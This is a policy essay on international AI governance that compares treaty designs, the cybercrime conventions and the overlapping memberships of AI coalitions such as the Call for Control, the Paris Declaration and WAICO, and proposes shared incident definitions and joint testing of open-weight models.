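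In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems by whose effort decides the outcome. Deflecting an asteroid would take a single best effort, so one capable country could do it for everyone. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the virus could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it. Vaccinators kept going until the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977.

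How many states must take part depends on what the rule covers. Limits on the largest training runs require only the few states that could host one. Rules on publishing model weights are a weakest-link problem, because a model published in one country becomes available everywhere. Incident warnings become more useful with each country that joins, but a country that stays out mainly harms itself.

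### Two countries in front and others a few months behind

American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, compared with 15 from China and three from Europe, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. In late 2026 the strongest models available to the public came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Computing power is similarly concentrated, and by the Scientific Panel's figures, a deal between the United States and China would cover about nine tenths of the capacity in the world's largest AI supercomputers.

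Enforcing such a deal would require a few more governments. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits on them. Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would object if it tried to join a UN treaty as a state. A convention that all 193 UN members ratified would still leave out the place where most of these chips are made, unless negotiators found another status for Taiwan. The World Trade Organization did so in 2002, when it admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

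The leaders' advantage does not last long. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

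If an American developer's closed model became able to break into well-defended networks in January, then by Epoch's figure anyone could download a model with similar skill by August. A deal that covered only the leading companies would give defenders about half a year to prepare, which is useful but well short of control. The figures also count against a coalition without China, which Amodei reportedly suggested to the G7, because the closest follower would be outside it. If China joined, and the agreement covered the publication of models as well as their training, it would cover both the leaders and their closest followers.

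A universal forum is weaker if the leading power rejects it. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that American opposition had greatly reduced the Dialogue's relevance in the near term. That is plainly right for limits on training, since ratification by the United States would matter more than ratification by a hundred other countries. It is less convincing for incident warnings, which Australia needed and could have received from any country that noticed the intrusion.

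### The 118 countries on the outside

At the Security Council in September 2025, China warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", CSIS reports. A year earlier, for its report *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-level Advisory Body had checked which countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the Council of Europe's treaty talks and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. The G7's seven members had joined all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none.

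Camelli and de Mooij still used that figure in 2026, but it is out of date, mainly because of the Global Dialogue, for which 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva. Only 75 UN members had belonged to any of the seven initiatives, so at least 88 of the countries in Geneva had been in none. Guterres put the number of newcomers at 111. That fits the Advisory Body's list only if at least 23 of the 75 stayed away, so he may have counted differently.

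WAICO has brought in fewer. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Brazil, Russia and Serbia among the first signatories. Indonesia signed the same day, and Fudan University records Georgia's signature two weeks later. All five, like China, had already taken part in at least one initiative on the Advisory Body's list, through the G20 or the Council of Europe. So at most 32 of WAICO's 38 founding members can have come from the 118 countries in none of those initiatives, and at least 86 countries remain outside both WAICO and the listed initiatives.

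The coalitions have brought in few of the countries that had been in none of the seven initiatives. Such countries made up only two of the 20 that launched the Call for Control (Bahrain and Kazakhstan) and two of the nine governments in the Paris Declaration (Bahrain and Sierra Leone).

Neither a seat in Geneva nor a vote in WAICO gives the newcomers any say over how American or Chinese companies test their models.

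### Whose ratification a treaty should wait for

A treaty's entry-into-force clause sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify the treaty before it binds anyone. Drafters can use this clause to partly settle the choice between having many members and having the right ones.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force |
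| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Any 40 states | In force from March 1999, without China, India, Russia or the United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any 50 states | In force from January 2021, without any nuclear-armed state |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 states with two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals | In force from January 1989, with the main producers |

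The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. This rule meant that no nuclear power would have to give up testing for good while a rival stayed free to carry on. But it gave each of the 44 a veto, and the ratifications of nine are still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, and India objected in 1996 to a clause that put pressure on it by name.

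The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has benefited its signatories even though it has not entered into force. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs a network of about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. No other country openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025. The main thing the signatories lack is on-site inspection, which the treaty allows only once it is in force.

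The Mine Ban Treaty's drafters took the opposite course. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States restricted its use of mines for years without joining. But members with a hostile neighbour outside the treaty carried most of the risk. After Russia laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave.

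The nuclear prohibition treaty has had no such departures, partly because its members had no nuclear weapons to give up. The treaty condemns the weapons in law and requires members to help people harmed by their use or testing, but it has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals.

An AI treaty could use different entry-into-force clauses for different duties. Reporting incidents doesn't make a government weaker if a rival refuses to report, so a convention on warnings could safely start after about 30 ratifications. A government that stops its developers from training larger models may fall behind its rivals, as Finland feared it would without landmines. A protocol on training limits would therefore have to require ratification by the United States and China, or by states with a minimum share of computing power, as the Montreal Protocol did with chemicals. The states whose ratification was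 needed could then block only the protocol, not the convention.

Latin American governments weakened this kind of veto in 1967. Their Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons in the region, was due to take effect once every state there had joined, but any state could waive that condition for itself. Most did, so the treaty was in force among them for decades before Cuba became the last to ratify in 2002. A similar waiver in an AI protocol would let states such as Britain or France accept the limits early without forcing others to do so.

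### One central body or many smaller ones

So far, states have chosen many forums. *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, examines whether that is a mistake, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements.

They found two arguments for a central institution. It can carry more political weight than several small ones, and it is cheaper to take part in, which matters to a ministry that can afford to send only one official to one set of meetings. But a central institution takes a long time to create and may be too rigid when the technology changes. Its founders must also choose between strict rules, which deter states from joining, and rules mild enough for every state to accept, which may achieve little.

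Other effects, such as forum shopping, depend on how states design the institution. A government that forum shops takes an issue wherever it expects the best result. In the 1980s the United States moved talks on intellectual property from a UN agency, where developing countries were resisting it, into trade negotiations, where it had more to bargain with. A single AI body would make such moves harder. But forum shopping can also help. If one government blocks progress in a forum, for example, the others can go elsewhere.

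Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could help, but that being stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for now and recommended watching whether the various bodies organised themselves or proved inadequate.

Lewin Schmitt's *Mapping Global AI Governance* (2022) describes a fragmented system that was beginning to organise itself around the OECD, because governments trusted its expertise. Later events partly supported this account. In 2024, the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada, France and other governments had launched as a separate body in 2020, merged its work with the OECD's. Wyckoff, who argued for networked cooperation in 2025, goes further and treats the spread of forums as an advantage.

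Both accounts predate WAICO. A system centred on the OECD suits its 38 members and the countries that expect to join, but China and most developing countries neither belong nor expect to join. WAICO now gives them a centre of their own, and the evidence so far suggests that the forums are forming two groups.

Most of the evidence of coordination within the Western group is in written texts. The Paris text, as the Government of the Netherlands published it, credits the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the G7's meeting at Évian, the Security Council's September session and the Call for Control with laying the groundwork. It also says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signatories evidently knew of one another's work, but none of these forums had produced a common definition of an incident for them to adopt.

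### Two treaties on cybercrime

Governments have already faced this question with computer crime. The Council of Europe drafted the Budapest Convention with help from Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States, and opened it for signature in November 2001. Its parties make hacking, computer fraud and similar acts crimes in their own law, and give their police powers to secure electronic evidence. Each also runs a 24-hour contact point for requests from the others.

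Russia belonged to the Council of Europe at the time but never signed. It objected mainly to a clause that lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, as long as someone entitled to disclose the data consents. Other states, including India, disliked the idea of joining a treaty they had not helped write. Russia drew on this resentment in 2019 when it sponsored the General Assembly resolution that opened negotiations on a UN convention.

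| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The Council of Europe and four partners | All UN members that wished to take part |
| How others join | By invitation, which existing parties must approve unanimously | Any state may join |
| Offences | Hacking, fraud, child abuse material, copyright infringement | Largely the same without copyright, plus online grooming and sharing intimate images without consent |
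| Electronic evidence that parties can request | Evidence of any crime | Evidence of the listed offences and of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Membership | About 80 parties | 72 signatories at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025 |

China, Russia, Britain and the EU signed the convention in Hanoi, but the United States did not. The convention stays open for signature until the end of 2026 and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

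The UN cybercrime convention is less of a Russian victory than its origin suggests. Russia's 2021 draft included offences related to extremism and incitement to subversive activities, but other delegations kept these out. Most of the final offences follow those in the older Budapest Convention, which gave the UN negotiators wording that police and courts already knew.

Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected mainly to the rules on sharing evidence, because in some countries criticising the government or having a same-sex relationship can bring a sentence of four years or more. The convention lets a state refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, but its limits on surveillance depend largely on each country's own law. In August 2024 delegates voted 102 to 23 against Iran's proposal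 to delete a clause saying that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights.

Parties to the Budapest Convention can request evidence of any crime, so the wording does not fully explain the alarm. Much of the difference is in membership, because a treaty open to every state includes governments whose requests others have good reason to distrust. An AI incident system open to every state would have the same problem. Delangue's proposal to share full agent traces would make it worse, because the record of what an agent did may include what its users wrote. A register for all states should include technical details of the failure but leave out users' data.

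The two cybercrime treaties have so far complemented each other more than they have competed. The Budapest Convention had about 65 parties when the General Assembly voted in 2019 to start drafting a UN treaty, and has gained roughly 15 since. Britain and France belong to it and have also signed the UN treaty, which leaves existing agreements between its parties in place. Negotiating an overlapping treaty still took five years, and the argument is not over, because the General Assembly also provided for talks on a protocol that could add more offences.

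The AI coalitions should take the grievance behind the UN convention seriously. If they write a testing standard without Africa and Latin America, China or Russia will be able to use the same grievance.

### Who has joined what

The memberships of the Call for Control, the Paris Declaration and WAICO overlap very little.

| Joined | Countries |
|---|---|
| The Call and Paris | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
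| The Call and WAICO | Kazakhstan |
| The Call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris only | Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone |
| WAICO only | China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam and about 30 others |
| None of them | The United States, India, South Korea and about 130 others |

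The table uses the list of 20 countries that Finland's president published at the Call's launch. Stanciuc counted 21 a day later, and both texts remain open to new signatories. The overlap with WAICO could be slightly larger than the table shows. AsiaOne did not name the ten African countries it reported as signing on the first day, and they might include Kenya, South Africa or Sierra Leone.

Kazakhstan is certainly in both camps. Its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The next day its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, Xinhua reports. In September, Tokayev signed the Call.

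Kazakhstan gave up nothing by joining both WAICO and the Call, because neither text contains a duty that conflicts with the other. Its case shows that a country can belong to both groups and that their sponsors tolerate it, but not that Kazakhstan can bring the groups closer. Better evidence of that would be a Kazakh proposal that WAICO's Council adopt the incident reports or model tests that the Call's signatories use. Georgia has a similar opportunity, since it has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's AI convention.

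The larger gap is between the two leading powers. The United States belongs to none of the three bodies and China belongs only to its own, WAICO, so no exchange between the coalitions and WAICO would bring in American rules. Outside the UN, the two countries discuss AI with each other only in bilateral talks and in groups such as the G20 and APEC.

### Ways to link the forums

The Center on International Cooperation described the coalitions, the US–China arrangement and the UN's universal processes as three scales of activity, and suggested that they might eventually meet at the UN. That would be only a formality unless the forums had something practical in common.

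Parallel forums could most easily share a format for incident reports, and cybercrime again offers a precedent. In 1997 the G8 group of rich countries set up a network of contact points that police could reach at any hour. The Budapest Convention included the same idea four years later, and the UN convention also includes it and allows states to use existing networks. One national office can therefore serve all three. An AI contact point could do the same for the US–China channel, the Paris signatories and a UN register, provided that the states involved use the same definition of an incident.

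The first workable definition will probably spread to the other forums, which helps only if the definition is good. If the coalitions published theirs before the United States and China agreed on one, the two countries would have to explain why they wanted a narrower definition.

Testing could provide another link. China is outside the International Network of testing institutes, and American officials would object to sharing closed models with Chinese evaluators. Open-weight models avoid that difficulty because every laboratory already has access to the same files. Institutes in London, Singapore and Shanghai could run identical tests on the same open-weight model and compare results without revealing secrets. WAICO members without an institute could send trainees.

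Formal ties with the UN take longer to set up but are harder to abandon. Any institution that grows out of the Call could sign a relationship agreement with the UN, as the OPCW has done and WAICO could do. The agreement would let the General Assembly ask questions about the institution's work but not control it.

Every link also takes staff time, which burdens small governments most. Requiring all the forums to approve each change would be worse, because a government that disliked a stricter standard could block it in whichever forum had the weakest rules. It would be safer for each forum to publish its definitions and test methods and let the others copy them. The Scientific Panel could compare them in one of its briefs without prescribing anything. If it did so before the two-day Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, delegates would have a short list of specific differences to discuss.
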